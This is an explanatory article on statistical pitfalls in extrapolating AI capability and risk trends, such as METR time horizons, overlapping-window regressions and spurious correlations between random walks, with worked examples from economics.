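# Statistical pitfalls in extrapolating multi-year trends in AI capability and risk indicators

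## What a trend forecast assumes

Trend extrapolation forecasts a quantity by fitting a curve to its past values and extending the curve to a later date. Researchers use it widely to estimate when AI systems will reach a given ability. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) discuss it alongside expert surveys, prediction markets and models of computing power. They count its use of observable data as a strength, but note that it assumes continuity and so cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau. The curves are often fitted to a dozen or so points spanning a few years, and statistical methods that work well on large, independent samples can give badly wrong results on such data.

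The best-known example comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 software and research tasks that take a skilled person from one second to 30 hours. They timed people on most of the tasks and tested 12 frontier models (the most capable of their day) on the same tasks. For each model, they fitted a curve of success rate against human time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. The horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, released in 2025. On a logarithmic scale, the horizons lie close to a straight line against release date, doubling every 207 days. If extended, the line reaches 167 hours, a month of human work, around the middle of 2029.

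### From a slope to a date

If a quantity $h$ grows by a constant percentage, its logarithm is a straight line in time, $\ln h = a + bt$. Each doubling adds $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ to the logarithm, so

$$\text{doubling time} = \frac{\ln 2}{b}.$$

A slope of 1.22 a year, for example, gives a doubling time of 0.693/1.22 = 0.57 years, or 207 days. At that rate, the horizon grows by a factor of $e^{1.22}$, about 3.4, each year.

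The forecast date is calculated from the number of doublings remaining. Going from 110 minutes to 167 hours is a factor of 91, or 6.5 doublings, which take about 3.7 years at 207 days each. Any error in the doubling time is multiplied by the same 6.5. Kwa and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days for the doubling time, so the forecast dates for reaching 167 hours differ by 16 months between the two ends of the interval.

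That interval comes from a bootstrap, a method that recomputes an estimate on many random resamples of the data, in this case resamples of the tasks and of the models' attempts at them. It shows how far the slope might move with a different draw of similar tasks, but not how far it might have moved had AI development gone differently. For the one-month date, the paper gives an 80% range of mid-2028 to mid-2030 (mid-2031 in another passage). It attributes most of the real uncertainty to future changes in the trend and the gap between test tasks and real work, neither of which the range covers.

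### What the indicators measure

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers often don't disclose it, so analysts estimate it from the model's size and data or from the chips used and the running time. Each release adds a data point, and the full dataset covers hundreds of models. The frontier series is much shorter because it includes only models that used more compute than any before them. Sarma and colleagues estimate that training compute has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, doubling every five to six months. Kwa and colleagues cite an older estimate that it doubled every 3.4 months from 2012 to 2018, which is more than elevenfold a year. The two estimates cover different years and include different systems.

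A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of problems that a model gets right. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% in 2024. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, explains that a benchmark can only distinguish between models that score in the middle of its range, and that models pass through this range quickly. A bounded score is therefore a poor long-run indicator. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, so one benchmark rarely yields a long data series.

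The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by joining many benchmarks together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. Each model $m$ has one capability number $C_m$, each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a steepness $\alpha_b$, and the expected score is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The paper's fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairs. Since every number comes out of one joint fit, new data can revise old values. Only record-setting models enter the growth estimate, which is 0.55 units a year on the paper's scale (the public index uses a different one). The paper also maps capability to time horizon, with each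 unit adding 3.69 to the natural log of the horizon. That makes 2.03 a year in logs and a doubling time of 4.1 months. A footnote does this sum and gets about four months; the main text has about five.

METR publishes time horizons at irregular intervals. The log in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has additions on 15 dates between March 2025 and May 2026, one day to ten weeks apart, and METR warns readers not to treat it as a complete record of the most capable models. When METR (2026) re-estimated its horizons in January 2026 on a larger suite of 228 tasks, it covered 14 models, of which 11 had set records. Those models are the whole sample for many arguments about the pace of AI. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*,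 report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

Incident counts track risk instead of capability. Database editors collect reports of harm involving AI, many from the press, merge reports of the same event, and count the resulting incidents by month or year. Ten years of annual totals provide ten data points. A rising total can reflect more harm per use, more use, or more reporting, and the count alone can't separate these causes.

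### Reading a fitted line

A made-up example can introduce most of the vocabulary. Suppose five models appear one year apart, with horizons of 1, 4, 8, 64 and 128 minutes. These horizons are 0, 2, 3, 6 and 7 doublings above one minute.

The **least-squares line** is the straight line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical gaps to the points. Here it starts at zero and rises 1.8 doublings a year, or one doubling every 6.7 months. The gaps, called **residuals**, are 0, +0.2, −0.6, +0.6 and −0.2.

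The **standard error** of the slope is the typical amount by which the slope would vary if chance dealt a fresh set of residuals of the same general size. It depends on the squared residuals, which sum to 0.80, on the number of points $n$, and on how widely the dates $t$ spread around their mean $\bar t$:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.80/(n-2)}{\sum (t-\bar t)^2}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.80/3}{10}} = 0.16.$$

The **t-statistic** is the slope divided by its standard error, here 11. If there were no trend, five points with independent residuals would give a t-statistic above 3.2 or below −3.2 only 5% of the time, so 11 looks like overwhelming evidence of a trend. **R-squared** is the share of the variation in the points that the line accounts for. The squared distances of the five values from their average sum to 33.2, so R-squared is 1 − 0.80/33.2 = 0.98.

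A very high R-squared is much easier to get with few data points, as Ho and colleagues caution about one of their own results. They found that their capability score accounts for 85% of the variation in log time horizons. Scores on FrontierMath, a single mathematics benchmark, account for 97%, but that figure is based on only about ten models.

The standard error also has a weakness, because its formula treats each residual as independent information. **Autocorrelation** measures how closely each residual is related to the one before. It is the sum of the products of neighbouring residuals, divided by the sum of the squared residuals. Five residuals of +1 followed by five of −1 give 7/10, or 0.7, so knowing one residual tells you a lot about the next. By a common approximation, ten readings with an autocorrelation of 0.7 estimate their average about as precisely as two independent readings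 would. The effective sample size is then two, and a formula that uses ten will give a standard error that is far too small. Overlapping windows cause the same problem because neighbouring values share data.

### Two models of the same rise

How bad this gets depends on what kind of process made the points. With a **fixed trend**, the series has a line to return to:

$$y_t = a + bt + e_t.$$

A lab releases an unusually strong model, the series jumps one doubling above the line, and later models fall back towards it. With a **random walk with drift**, there is no such line:

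$$y_t = y_{t-1} + b + e_t.$$

Each period adds the average step $b$ and a shock $e_t$, and the shock's effect is permanent. The strong model therefore raises every later value by one doubling.

A fixed trend with noise and a random walk with drift can look identical on a chart of a dozen points, but their forecasts start from different places and their errors grow at different rates. If the typical yearly shock is one doubling, a forecast from a fixed trend whose line we know exactly misses by about one doubling at any horizon. Under a random walk the shocks accumulate, so the typical miss grows with the square root of time, from one doubling after a year to two after four years. At 207 days per doubling, two doublings are nearly 14 months.

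In Kwa and colleagues' fit to METR's data, o3 sits above the long-run trend line by more than chance would easily explain. They read the forecast date from the line, which gives mid-2029 and assumes that o3's lead will fade. Counting 6.5 doublings forward at the same rate from o3's release in April 2025 gives December 2028, half a year earlier, and assumes that the lead will last.

### Four claims

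People draw at least four conclusions from charts like this one:

1. The indicator grows.
2. One indicator predicts another.
3. The growth rate has changed.
4. The indicator will cross a threshold by a given date.

Growth is by far the easiest assumption to establish. The rise from two seconds to 110 minutes is a factor of 3,300, or nearly 12 doublings, and a tenfold error in either measurement would account for little more than three of them. Because this claim is only about the past, it doesn't depend on whether the series follows a fixed trend or a random walk. A frontier series tracks the best result so far, so it never falls and can rise by chance even if nothing improves. For example, the expected score from one roll of a die is 3.5, but the expected best of ten rolls is 5.8. This effect could matter for a small rise, but it can't produce a factor of 3,300.

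Prediction requires much more than a close fit. Replacing the dates of the five invented horizons with the height of a child who grows the same number of centimetres every year leaves the t-statistic at 11 and R-squared at 0.98, because any series that rises at a constant rate fits as well as the dates do. Two rising indicators will correlate even if they are unrelated, and persistence makes them look more closely related. Better evidence would come from departures from trend, for instance if unusually large jumps in compute regularly came before unusually large jumps in capability, but a dozen points contain very few such departures.

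Claiming that growth has changed requires comparing two slopes, each estimated from only part of the data, and a shorter span makes a slope less certain. If the five invented points covered two years instead of four, with the same residuals, the standard error of the slope would double. METR's January 2026 estimates gave a doubling time of 197 days for the series from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024 (METR has since corrected an error in the method). That pattern could mean acceleration, or it could partly reflect the choice of start dates. Kwa and colleagues had low confidence in their own 2024–2025 trend because it rested on seven frontier models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated in November 2026 that a benchmark index of Anthropic's models had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025,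 with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Whether such an interval is wide enough depends on how persistent the deviations from the trend are, and on whether the analyst picked the break date before or after looking at the data.

A threshold date is the most demanding forecast to make from a trend because it depends on the slope, on that slope persisting, and on the level, which isn't needed to estimate a growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in human completion times through METR's analysis. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such a shift would not change the slope, but it would move the crossing date by 1.2 doublings, or about eight months in either direction at 207 days per doubling.

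Fitting a straight line to the logarithm of time horizons also assumes that every tenfold increase is the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If so, steady improvement in the underlying ability would make the horizon grow quickly in some ranges and slowly in others, and a line fitted to a period of fast growth would give too early a date for reaching the threshold.

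## How overlapping windows create apparent long-run trends

Monthly changes in an indicator are usually noisy, so analysts often chart its change over the past one or three years instead, recalculated every month. This makes the line much smoother and loses few points, but neighbouring points then share most of their data. This overlap alone can produce long swings, agreement between different windows and a high R-squared, even if the monthly changes are purely random.

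### How much neighbouring windows share

Let $d_t$ be the change in the indicator in month $t$. Suppose that the monthly changes are independent and all have the same variance $\sigma^2$ (the average squared distance from their mean). The indicator itself is then a random walk with drift, and its change over $h$ months is the sum of $h$ monthly changes:

$$y_t - y_{t-h} = d_{t-h+1} + \dots + d_t.$$

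The variances of independent changes add up, so this sum has variance $h\sigma^2$. Moving the window forward by $j$ months drops the $j$ oldest changes and adds $j$ new ones. The two windows still share $h-j$ changes, which give them a covariance of $(h-j)\sigma^2$. Dividing by the variance gives their correlation:

$$\text{corr}(j) = \frac{(h-j)\sigma^2}{h\sigma^2} = 1 - \frac{j}{h}.$$

Once $j$ reaches $h$, the windows share nothing and the correlation is zero.

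Six years of data contain 72 monthly changes and 72 − 36 + 1 = 37 windows of 36 months. Neighbouring windows share 35 of their 36 months, so their correlation is about 0.97. Windows a year apart still have a correlation of 0.67. Only the first and last windows share no data, so a chart with 37 points contains just two separate three-year changes.

Averaging all 37 windows is even less informative than averaging those two. The middle months fall in 36 windows each, while the first and last months fall in only one, so the average gives the middle months far more weight. Summing the squared weights gives the average a variance of 23.7$\sigma^2$, compared with 36$\sigma^2$ for a single window, so the effective sample size is 36/23.7, or about 1.5. The usual standard error would typically be about eight times too small, partly because it treats the windows as 37 independent observations and partly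 because overlapping windows are so similar that their spread understates how much a three-year change can vary.

This calculation applies to shocks that last. If an indicator follows a fixed trend with independent noise, its three-year change varies only with the noise at the two ends of the window. Neighbouring windows have different ends, so their overlap does little to create an apparent trend. Rolling totals and moving averages, however, include every reading in the window. A 12-month rolling count of incidents has a correlation of 11/12, or about 0.92, with the previous month's figure even if the monthly counts are independent.

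### Waves made from noise

Suppose someone tosses a coin 12 times, scores heads as +1 and tails as −1, and gets H H T H H H T T T H T T, six of each in no obvious order. The running total of the last four tosses goes 2, 2, 2, 2, 0, −2, −2, −2, −2, which looks like a plateau followed by a collapse. Statisticians call this the Slutsky–Yule effect, after Eugen Slutsky and Udny Yule, who showed in the 1920s that summing or averaging random numbers can produce convincing cycles.

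A longer window makes longer waves. If the monthly noise follows a normal distribution, a moving average over $h$ months crosses its long-run level once every

$$\frac{\pi}{\arccos(1 - 1/h)}$$

months on average. Raw noise crosses every two months. A 12-month average crosses about every eight months and a 36-month average about every 13. In the six-year example, the 37 points would cross the true average only about three times. Much of the chart could be one long climb, and a reader could easily take it for an acceleration when the underlying growth rate had never changed.

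### Why R-squared rises with the horizon

Overlapping windows do more damage when an analyst uses them to test whether one quantity predicts another. A **long-horizon regression** takes the value of a predictor today, $x_t$, and fits a line to the indicator's change over the next $h$ months:

$$y_{t+h} - y_t = \alpha_h + \beta_h x_t + \varepsilon_{t+h}.$$

The method is common in finance, where $y$ is typically the log value of a stock index and $x$ is a slow-moving ratio such as the dividend yield (dividends divided by price). Regressions of one-month returns on these ratios tend to give weak results, while the same regressions with five-year returns tend to give large coefficients and a high R-squared. For years, many economists read the five-year results as evidence that stock returns are predictable in the long run.

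The same pattern can arise by chance. Say the predictor has no connection with the indicator, but in this particular sample the one-month slope happens to come out at $\hat b$ instead of zero. If the predictor barely moves from month to month, then each of the next $h$ monthly changes is paired with almost the same value of $x$. The small accidental slopes add up, giving $\hat\beta_h \approx h\hat b$. The variance of the fitted line then grows with $h^2$, while that of the outcome grows only with $h$, so

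$$R^2_h \approx \frac{(h\hat b)^2\,\text{var}(x)}{h\sigma^2} = h\,R^2_1.$$

An R-squared of 0.5% that arises by chance at a one-month horizon grows to about 6% at one year and 30% at five years. A real relationship with a slow-moving predictor would produce much the same growth, so the rise can't distinguish a real relationship from a chance one.

Boudoukh, Richardson and Whitelaw (2005) showed in *The Myth of Long-Horizon Predictability* that estimates at different horizons are highly correlated even when stock returns are unpredictable. For a predictor as persistent as the dividend yield, the one-year slope has a correlation of 99% with the two-year slope and 94% with the five-year slope. Even without predictability, the slopes and R-squared values should be roughly proportional to the horizon, as they are in actual stock data.

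Squaring these correlations shows that the one-year estimate accounts for 98% of the chance variation in the two-year estimate and 88% of that in the five-year estimate. Effects found at one, two and five years are therefore close to a single finding, and an unlucky sample would distort all three estimates together. METR's doubling times for periods starting in 2019, 2023 and 2024 call for similar caution, because each later sample lies inside the earlier ones.

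### How little overlap adds

Researchers use overlapping windows to get more observations from the same data. A 300-month series contains only five separate five-year windows but about 240 overlapping ones. In *Long-Horizon Predictability*, Boudoukh, Israel and Richardson (2018) concluded that the extra windows add little and that the effective samples remain small. They also found that standard adjustments for overlap leave t-statistics greatly overstated.

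Rearranging the sums shows why the benefit is so limited. Apart from some scaling, the estimated slope depends on each value of $x$ (measured from its average) multiplied by the $h$-month change that follows it. Grouping these products by monthly change instead gives

$$\sum_t x_t\,(d_{t+1} + \dots + d_{t+h}) = \sum_s d_s\,(x_{s-1} + \dots + x_{s-h}),$$

with fewer terms at the ends of the sample. The right-hand side contains no overlapping changes. Britten-Jones, Neuberger and Nolte (2011), in *Improved Inference in Regression with Overlapping Observations*, used this fact to rewrite any overlapping regression as a regression of one-period changes on transformed predictors, with numerically identical coefficients. However many windows an analyst cuts, the estimate comes from the same monthly changes.

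*Biases in Long-Horizon Predictive Regressions* (Boudoukh, Israel and Richardson, 2020) reports overlapping regressions with a 60-month horizon on 100,000 simulated histories, in which the predictor had an autocorrelation of 0.95 and no power to forecast returns. For comparison, the right-hand column below gives the average R-squared from a regression on as many independent points as there are non-overlapping windows, again with an unrelated predictor. For $n$ points and normally distributed noise, that average is $1/(n-1)$.

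| Months of data | Separate 60-month windows | Average R-squared in the simulation | Average with that many independent points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 5 | 29.6% | 25.0% |
| 600 | 10 | 14.7% | 11.1% |
| 1,200 | 20 | 7.3% | 5.3% |

In every row, the overlapping regression produces more spurious fit than a regression on the few independent points would. Here, an R-squared of 30% from a few hundred monthly observations is the average result when no relationship exists, though it could be mistaken for a substantial discovery.

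Real predictability barely changes the average R-squared. When the researchers gave the predictor a real effect, with a true one-month R-squared of 0.5%, the average at 60 months and 300 observations was 33.0%, compared with 29.6% when the predictor had no effect. Someone looking at a single history could not use R-squared to tell whether the effect was real.

### A bias that grows with the horizon

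Estimates can be biased, meaning wrong on average, as well as noisy. Even at a one-month horizon, a slope estimate is biased if the predictor is persistent and its unexpected changes tend to coincide with unexpected changes in the outcome. The dividend yield is an example, because a jump in share prices raises the return and lowers the yield in the same month.

Boudoukh and colleagues extended the known one-month result to longer horizons. With overlapping data and no true relationship, the bias in $\hat\beta_h$ is approximately

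$$-\frac{1}{T}\left[h(1+\rho) + 2\rho\,\frac{1-\rho^h}{1-\rho}\right]\frac{\sigma_{uv}}{\sigma_v^2},$$

where $T$ is the number of months in the sample and $\rho$ is the autocorrelation of the predictor. The covariance $\sigma_{uv}$ measures how far surprises in the outcome and the predictor move together, and $\sigma_v^2$ is the variance of the predictor's surprises.

With 600 months and $\rho$ = 0.95, the part of the formula before the final fraction rises from 0.006 at one month to 0.26 at 60 months, so the bias grows about 40-fold. A true effect would grow only about 19-fold, because the predictor drifts back towards its average and loses some of its influence. At long horizons the bias increases in proportion to $h/T$ and never levels off, so doubling both the sample length and the horizon does not reduce it.

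Overlapping regressions are somewhat more biased than regressions on separate windows, despite having many more observations. In the formulas, the bias is between zero and about 20% larger, and the difference is somewhat greater in the smallest simulated samples. Britten-Jones and colleagues attribute the bias to the persistent predictor and its correlated surprises rather than to overlap. This is compatible with the difference above, because the bias exists without overlap and overlap makes it moderately worse.

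For US stocks from 1947 to 2009, the raw slope on the dividend yield rises steadily as the horizon lengthens from one month to five years. After Boudoukh and colleagues subtracted the estimated bias, the remaining slopes were small. Across a wider set of valuation ratios, most of the evidence for predictability disappeared, with a couple of exceptions.

The same paper describes a less obvious version of the problem, which affects the many studies that regress one-month changes on a multi-year average, such as share prices relative to several years of earnings. By the rearrangement above, averaging the predictor has much the same effect as lengthening the outcome window. At 60 months, the bias in these regressions is 25% to 100% larger than in the ordinary overlapping version once both are on the same scale. An analyst who plots monthly benchmark gains against a three-year average of compute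 growth therefore still has the overlap problem, even though the outcome covers only one month.

The bias can also understate a relationship. In the stock market example, $\sigma_{uv}$ is negative, which pushes the slope up. If a single model release tends to raise both the compute and capability frontiers, then $\sigma_{uv}$ is positive and the formula implies a slope that is too low. The size of the error would differ because compute and capability both trend upwards, unlike the predictor in the formula. Still, a weak long-horizon slope isn't good evidence against a link either.

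### What long horizons can reveal

Long horizons are still useful, and one reason is measurement error. If an index grows by one unit a month and each reading is typically off by three units in either direction, the typical error in a measured change is about 4.2 units, however far apart the two readings are. That is more than four times one month's growth, but less than a fifth of the 24 units of growth over two years. Britten-Jones and colleagues cite researchers who found a common pattern in annual bond returns that a model built from monthly data missed, and who attributed the miss to measurement error.

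Slow responses are another reason to measure changes over several periods. Households may take several quarters to adjust their spending to news about their wealth, and studies that compare consumption with returns over several periods generally work better than those that use a single period. AI development plausibly has similar lags. A data centre ordered this year may affect models released two years from now, and a comparison of month-to-month changes in compute and capability would not capture this effect.

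*Horizon Effect in the Term Structure of Long-Run Risk-Return Trade-Offs* (Okou and Jacquier, 2014) uses US stock data from 1952 to 2009 to test whether a period of high market variance leads to higher returns over an equally long period afterwards. R-squared was below 0.5% at horizons of one to four years, then rose to 5% at five years, 37.6% at seven and 68.5% at ten. Apart from isolated results at one and six months, slopes were significant only at seven years and beyond. This pattern could be either a slow effect or an artefact.

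Each observation in a ten-year regression of this type needs ten years of past variance and ten years of subsequent returns. The 58 years of data contain only two non-overlapping observations, so an R-squared of 68.5% is much weaker evidence than it seems. Okou and Jacquier recognise this problem and designed a joint test that allows for the dependence between horizons. The test rejected equal slopes across horizons. But when they removed the intercept, so that zero variance implied zero expected excess return, the slopes beyond three months ranged only from 1.4 to 3.0, and the test no longer found a difference between horizons.

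They prefer the version without an intercept, based more on theory than on the long-window results. It agrees with a standard economic theory in which expected return is proportional to risk. If that version is right, the relationship holds at most horizons, and the very strong ten-year fit is largely due to the intercept, which is an extra free parameter.

A long horizon can be the right choice for studying a slow effect, but it doesn't supply more evidence. Britten-Jones and colleagues accept earlier findings that long-horizon regressions have no more power than short-horizon ones to detect predictability. An analyst who expects a two-year lag between compute and capability has a good reason to look at two-year changes, but must still count the separate two-year periods in the data, and most AI indicators have only two or three.

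### Price per token and price per task

When a data series is short, the estimated trend can depend heavily on the window. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) illustrates this in a study of how quickly the price of using AI models is falling for a given level of quality. Developers charge by the token, a chunk of text that is often shorter than a word, but customers care more about the price of a completed task. Newer "reasoning" models use many more tokens per task, so the price per token can fall while the price per task rises.

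The data consist of 21,024 posted prices from February 2024 to August 2026, matched where possible to a capability score for each model that combines many benchmarks in a similar way to the ECI. Within a window of several months, Zhu regressed the log price on capability and on a separate effect for each month:

$$\log p_{et} = \alpha + \beta\,\theta_e + \delta_t + \epsilon_{et}.$$

Here $p_{et}$ is the price of offering $e$ in month $t$, $\theta_e$ is its capability and $\delta_t$ tracks the price at constant capability. The window then moves forward by one month. Zhu took only the change between the last two months of each window and chained these changes into an index. The method uses windows because the extra price buyers pay for capability fell considerably over the period, and one regression on all the data would average out this decline.

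Figures on tokens per task were available for only 17 months. That is enough for eleven 7-month windows, of which two are separate, or for five 13-month windows, all of which overlap. The first version of the paper, from September 2026, reported these annual rates in log points, where −0.5 means a fall of about 39% a year:

| Window | Price per task | Months covered | Price per token | Months covered |
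|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | +0.49 | Sept 2025 – Aug 2026 | −0.50 | July 2024 – Aug 2026 |
| 13 months | −0.92 | Mar 2026 – Aug 2026 | −0.73 | Jan 2025 – Aug 2026 |

The price per task rose with the shorter window while the price per token fell, but with the 13-month window both fell, and the price per task fell faster. The longer window uses more data to estimate how price depends on capability, but it uses up so much of the series before producing its first change that the per-task index covers only five months. The index fell 32% in that time. Converting that fall to an annual rate multiplies the log change, and any error in it, by 2.4.

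Zhu's original claim was about the gap between the two rates over the same months, which is narrower than the paper's summary that the buyer's price "stopped falling". The estimated gap was 0.98, with an interval from 0.02 to 1.95. That interval barely excludes zero, and two simpler methods gave intervals that included zero. Zhu didn't treat the rise in the per-task rate as established, because its interval ran from −0.45 to +1.39. Zhu described the gap as being in the direction expected from growing token use, but imprecise in size.

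A rule fixed in advance selected the 7-month window because it was the longest that left at least 12 points common to both series. Zhu reported the 13-month result but did not count it as evidence, since it rested on only five monthly changes. Fixing such a rule in advance is good practice because it prevents an author from picking the window with the more striking result. But it can't make the chosen window reliable, and the 7-month result rested on eleven monthly changes, not many more than five.

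Zhu withdrew the per-task result in a November 2026 revision. The revised per-task estimates still change sign with the window: +0.79 a year with a 7-month window, −0.48 with a 13-month window, and +0.31 with a single regression on all the data. Every interval includes zero.

The price per token has a longer history and held up better, but it was also sensitive to the choice of end month. With 13-month windows, the quality-adjusted price fell by 0.73 a year up to August 2026 and by 0.51 up to July, so the final month accounted for about a third of the total decline. August was the only month with prices from live web pages instead of archived ones, and nearly every listing in the sample changed. Among the 203 models with a price in both months, the median change was zero. Zhu ended the main series in July and disclosed having decided this after seeing the August figure.

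The revised estimate is a fall of 0.51, with an interval of 0.11 to 0.89, so the data support a decline in quality-adjusted token prices over those 18 months reasonably well. With 7-month windows, the estimated fall is 0.31 and its interval includes zero. With 25-month windows, which leave only January to July 2026, the estimate is a slight rise. Zhu's revised paper says that a rate fitted to such a short period does not support a forecast.

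## How persistent indicators imitate trends and relationships

Overlapping windows make independent monthly changes look persistent. Many indicators are persistent even without them, because a gain made this year is still there next year. Two unrelated series of this kind can appear closely linked, and a single series can appear to follow a steady trend even when its steps are random. Economists call such a result a **spurious regression**, a least-squares fit that shows a strong relationship where none exists.

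### Nonsense correlations

The Church of England's share of all marriages and England's death rate both fell between 1866 and 1911. Yule (1926) used these two series to illustrate what he called "nonsense-correlations". Their correlation is 0.95, according to statpics' *Nonsense! Correlations!* (2014), a blog post on the paper. That would count as overwhelming evidence of a link in an ordinary significance test, but nobody thinks the decline in Church marriages lowered the death rate.

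Yule then made unrelated series by shuffling packs of playing cards. Ventosa-Santaulària (2009) reviews the results in *Spurious Regression*. When the series were independent random numbers, their correlation stayed close to zero. When Yule used running totals of random numbers, which are random walks, the correlation was often close to 1. When he took running totals of those totals, a correlation close to 1 was the most likely outcome.

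A running total carries every earlier shock forward, so even a long one may contain only a few separate movements. The marriage and mortality series each have 46 annual readings, but both did little more than decline. Any two series that each make one long movement will be strongly correlated, positively or negatively.

Later economists found equally absurd examples. Cumulative rainfall in the UK fits the British price level well, and the cumulative number of sunspots accounts for 82% of the variation in national income when both are in logs. Cumulative totals are especially likely to produce spurious relationships because they can only rise, so a cumulative count of AI incidents would probably fit British prices well too.

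### Regressing random walks on each other

In *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics* (1974), Granger and Newbold measured how often ordinary regression finds a relationship between unrelated series. They generated two independent random walks of 50 steps, regressed one on the other, and repeated this 100 times. The t-statistic exceeded 2 in absolute value 77 times, when it should have done so about five times. Its average absolute value was 4.5 instead of the expected 0.8, which suggested that the usual standard error was 5.6 times too small. They concluded that a researcher would need a t-statistic of about 11.2, not 2, to claim significance at the 5% level.

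They then regressed a random walk on up to five other, unrelated random walks at once. The table also gives results for regressions on step-to-step changes instead of levels. Adjusted R-squared is R-squared with a penalty for each extra predictor.

| Unrelated predictors | False findings, levels | Average adjusted R-squared, levels | False findings, changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 0.26 | 8% |
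| 2 | 78% | 0.34 | 4% |
| 3 | 93% | 0.46 | 2% |
| 4 | 95% | 0.55 | 10% |
| 5 | 96% | 0.59 | 6% |

The test produced false positives at roughly the intended 5% rate when applied to changes, though 100 runs are too few to estimate that rate precisely. When it was applied to levels, adding predictors made false positives more common, which is a warning to anyone who tries several indicators in search of one that tracks capability.

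Measurement noise doesn't eliminate the problem. When Granger and Newbold added independent noise to every random walk, regressions in levels still found false relationships 64% to 90% of the time. The series don't have to be exact random walks, either. Granger and Newbold calculated that two unrelated series with 20 readings each and an autocorrelation of 0.9 have an average R-squared of 0.47, even though both eventually return to a fixed average.

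A study of UK data from 1947 to 1962, a series about as short as many in AI, regressed consumption on other spending and the money stock. The adjusted R-squared was 0.99 in levels but −0.03 in yearly changes. The 0.99 was therefore no evidence that other spending or the money stock affected consumption, though the −0.03 doesn't prove that they had no effect.

Phillips (1986) proved in *Understanding Spurious Regressions in Econometrics* that more data makes a false relationship between two unrelated random walks look stronger, whereas more data would normally expose it. A walk of 1,000 steps, shrunk to fit the same page, looks much like a walk of 50, so the slope between two unrelated walks varies just as much with 1,000 points as with 50 and never settles at zero. But the usual standard error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of points, because its formula treats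 each point as new information. The t-statistic therefore grows in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, so four times as much data makes a false finding look twice as strong. In simulations by Ventosa-Santaulària, the share of false findings rose from 68% with 50 observations to 83% with 200 and 90% with 500.

AI indicators usually have drift as well. If two unrelated random walks both drift, the t-statistic grows in proportion to $T$ itself, because the steady rise in each accounts for more and more of the rise in the other. Adding the date as a second predictor removes the drift but leaves the random wandering, so the original problem remains.

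Economists still face this problem when they estimate the effect of an event such as German reunification. They often build a weighted average of other countries' output that tracks Germany's before the event, then measure how far Germany departs from it afterward. Shi, Xi and Xie (2025), in *A Synthetic Business Cycle Approach to Counterfactual Analysis with Nonstationary Macroeconomic Data*, warn that the match can be excellent even if the other countries' trends are unrelated to Germany's. The average then has no predictive power after the event, and researchers may mistake its error for the event's effect.

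### Regressing a random walk on time

A fitted trend is also a regression, with the date as the predictor. Nelson and Kang (1984), in *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, fitted straight lines to random walks with no drift. The average R-squared was about 0.44, however long the series, whereas for 17 independent readings it would be about 0.06. Ordinary tests were strongly biased towards finding a trend.

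Drift is obvious in most AI indicators, so the more useful question is what persistence does to the estimated growth rate. Suppose that

$$y_t = a + bt + u_t, \qquad t = 1, \dots, T,$$

where $u_t$ is the deviation from the line and follows a random walk whose shocks have variance $s^2$. The least-squares slope is then a weighted average of the changes from one point to the next:

$$\hat b = \sum_{k=1}^{T-1} w_k\,(y_{k+1} - y_k), \qquad w_k = \frac{6k(T-k)}{T(T^2-1)}.$$

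We can check this with the five invented models, whose horizons are 0, 2, 3, 6 and 7 doublings. The changes between consecutive models are 2, 1, 3 and 1 doublings. With weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, their weighted average is 1.8, the same slope as before.

Each change equals $b$ plus one independent shock, so the slope's variance is $s^2$ times the sum of the squared weights:

$$\text{true variance} = \frac{6(T^2+1)}{5T(T^2-1)}\,s^2 \approx \frac{1.2\,s^2}{T}.$$

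The usual formula divides the average squared residual by the spread of the dates, which is about $T^3/12$. But a fitted line follows much of the wandering, so the residuals are small. Their average square is only about $s^2T/15$. (That is 2/15, or 13%, of the average squared distance that a driftless walk strays from its starting point, close to the 14% that Nelson and Kang report for the variation left after detrending.) The formula therefore gives

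$$\text{reported variance} \approx \frac{s^2T/15}{T^3/12} = \frac{0.8\,s^2}{T^2}.$$

The true variance is larger by a factor of $1.5T$, so the t-statistic is too large by a factor of about $\sqrt{1.5T}$. With 17 points, this factor is about five (4.8 without the approximations). With five points, the exact factor is 2.4, and correcting for it reduces the t-statistic of 11 in the invented example to between 4 and 5.

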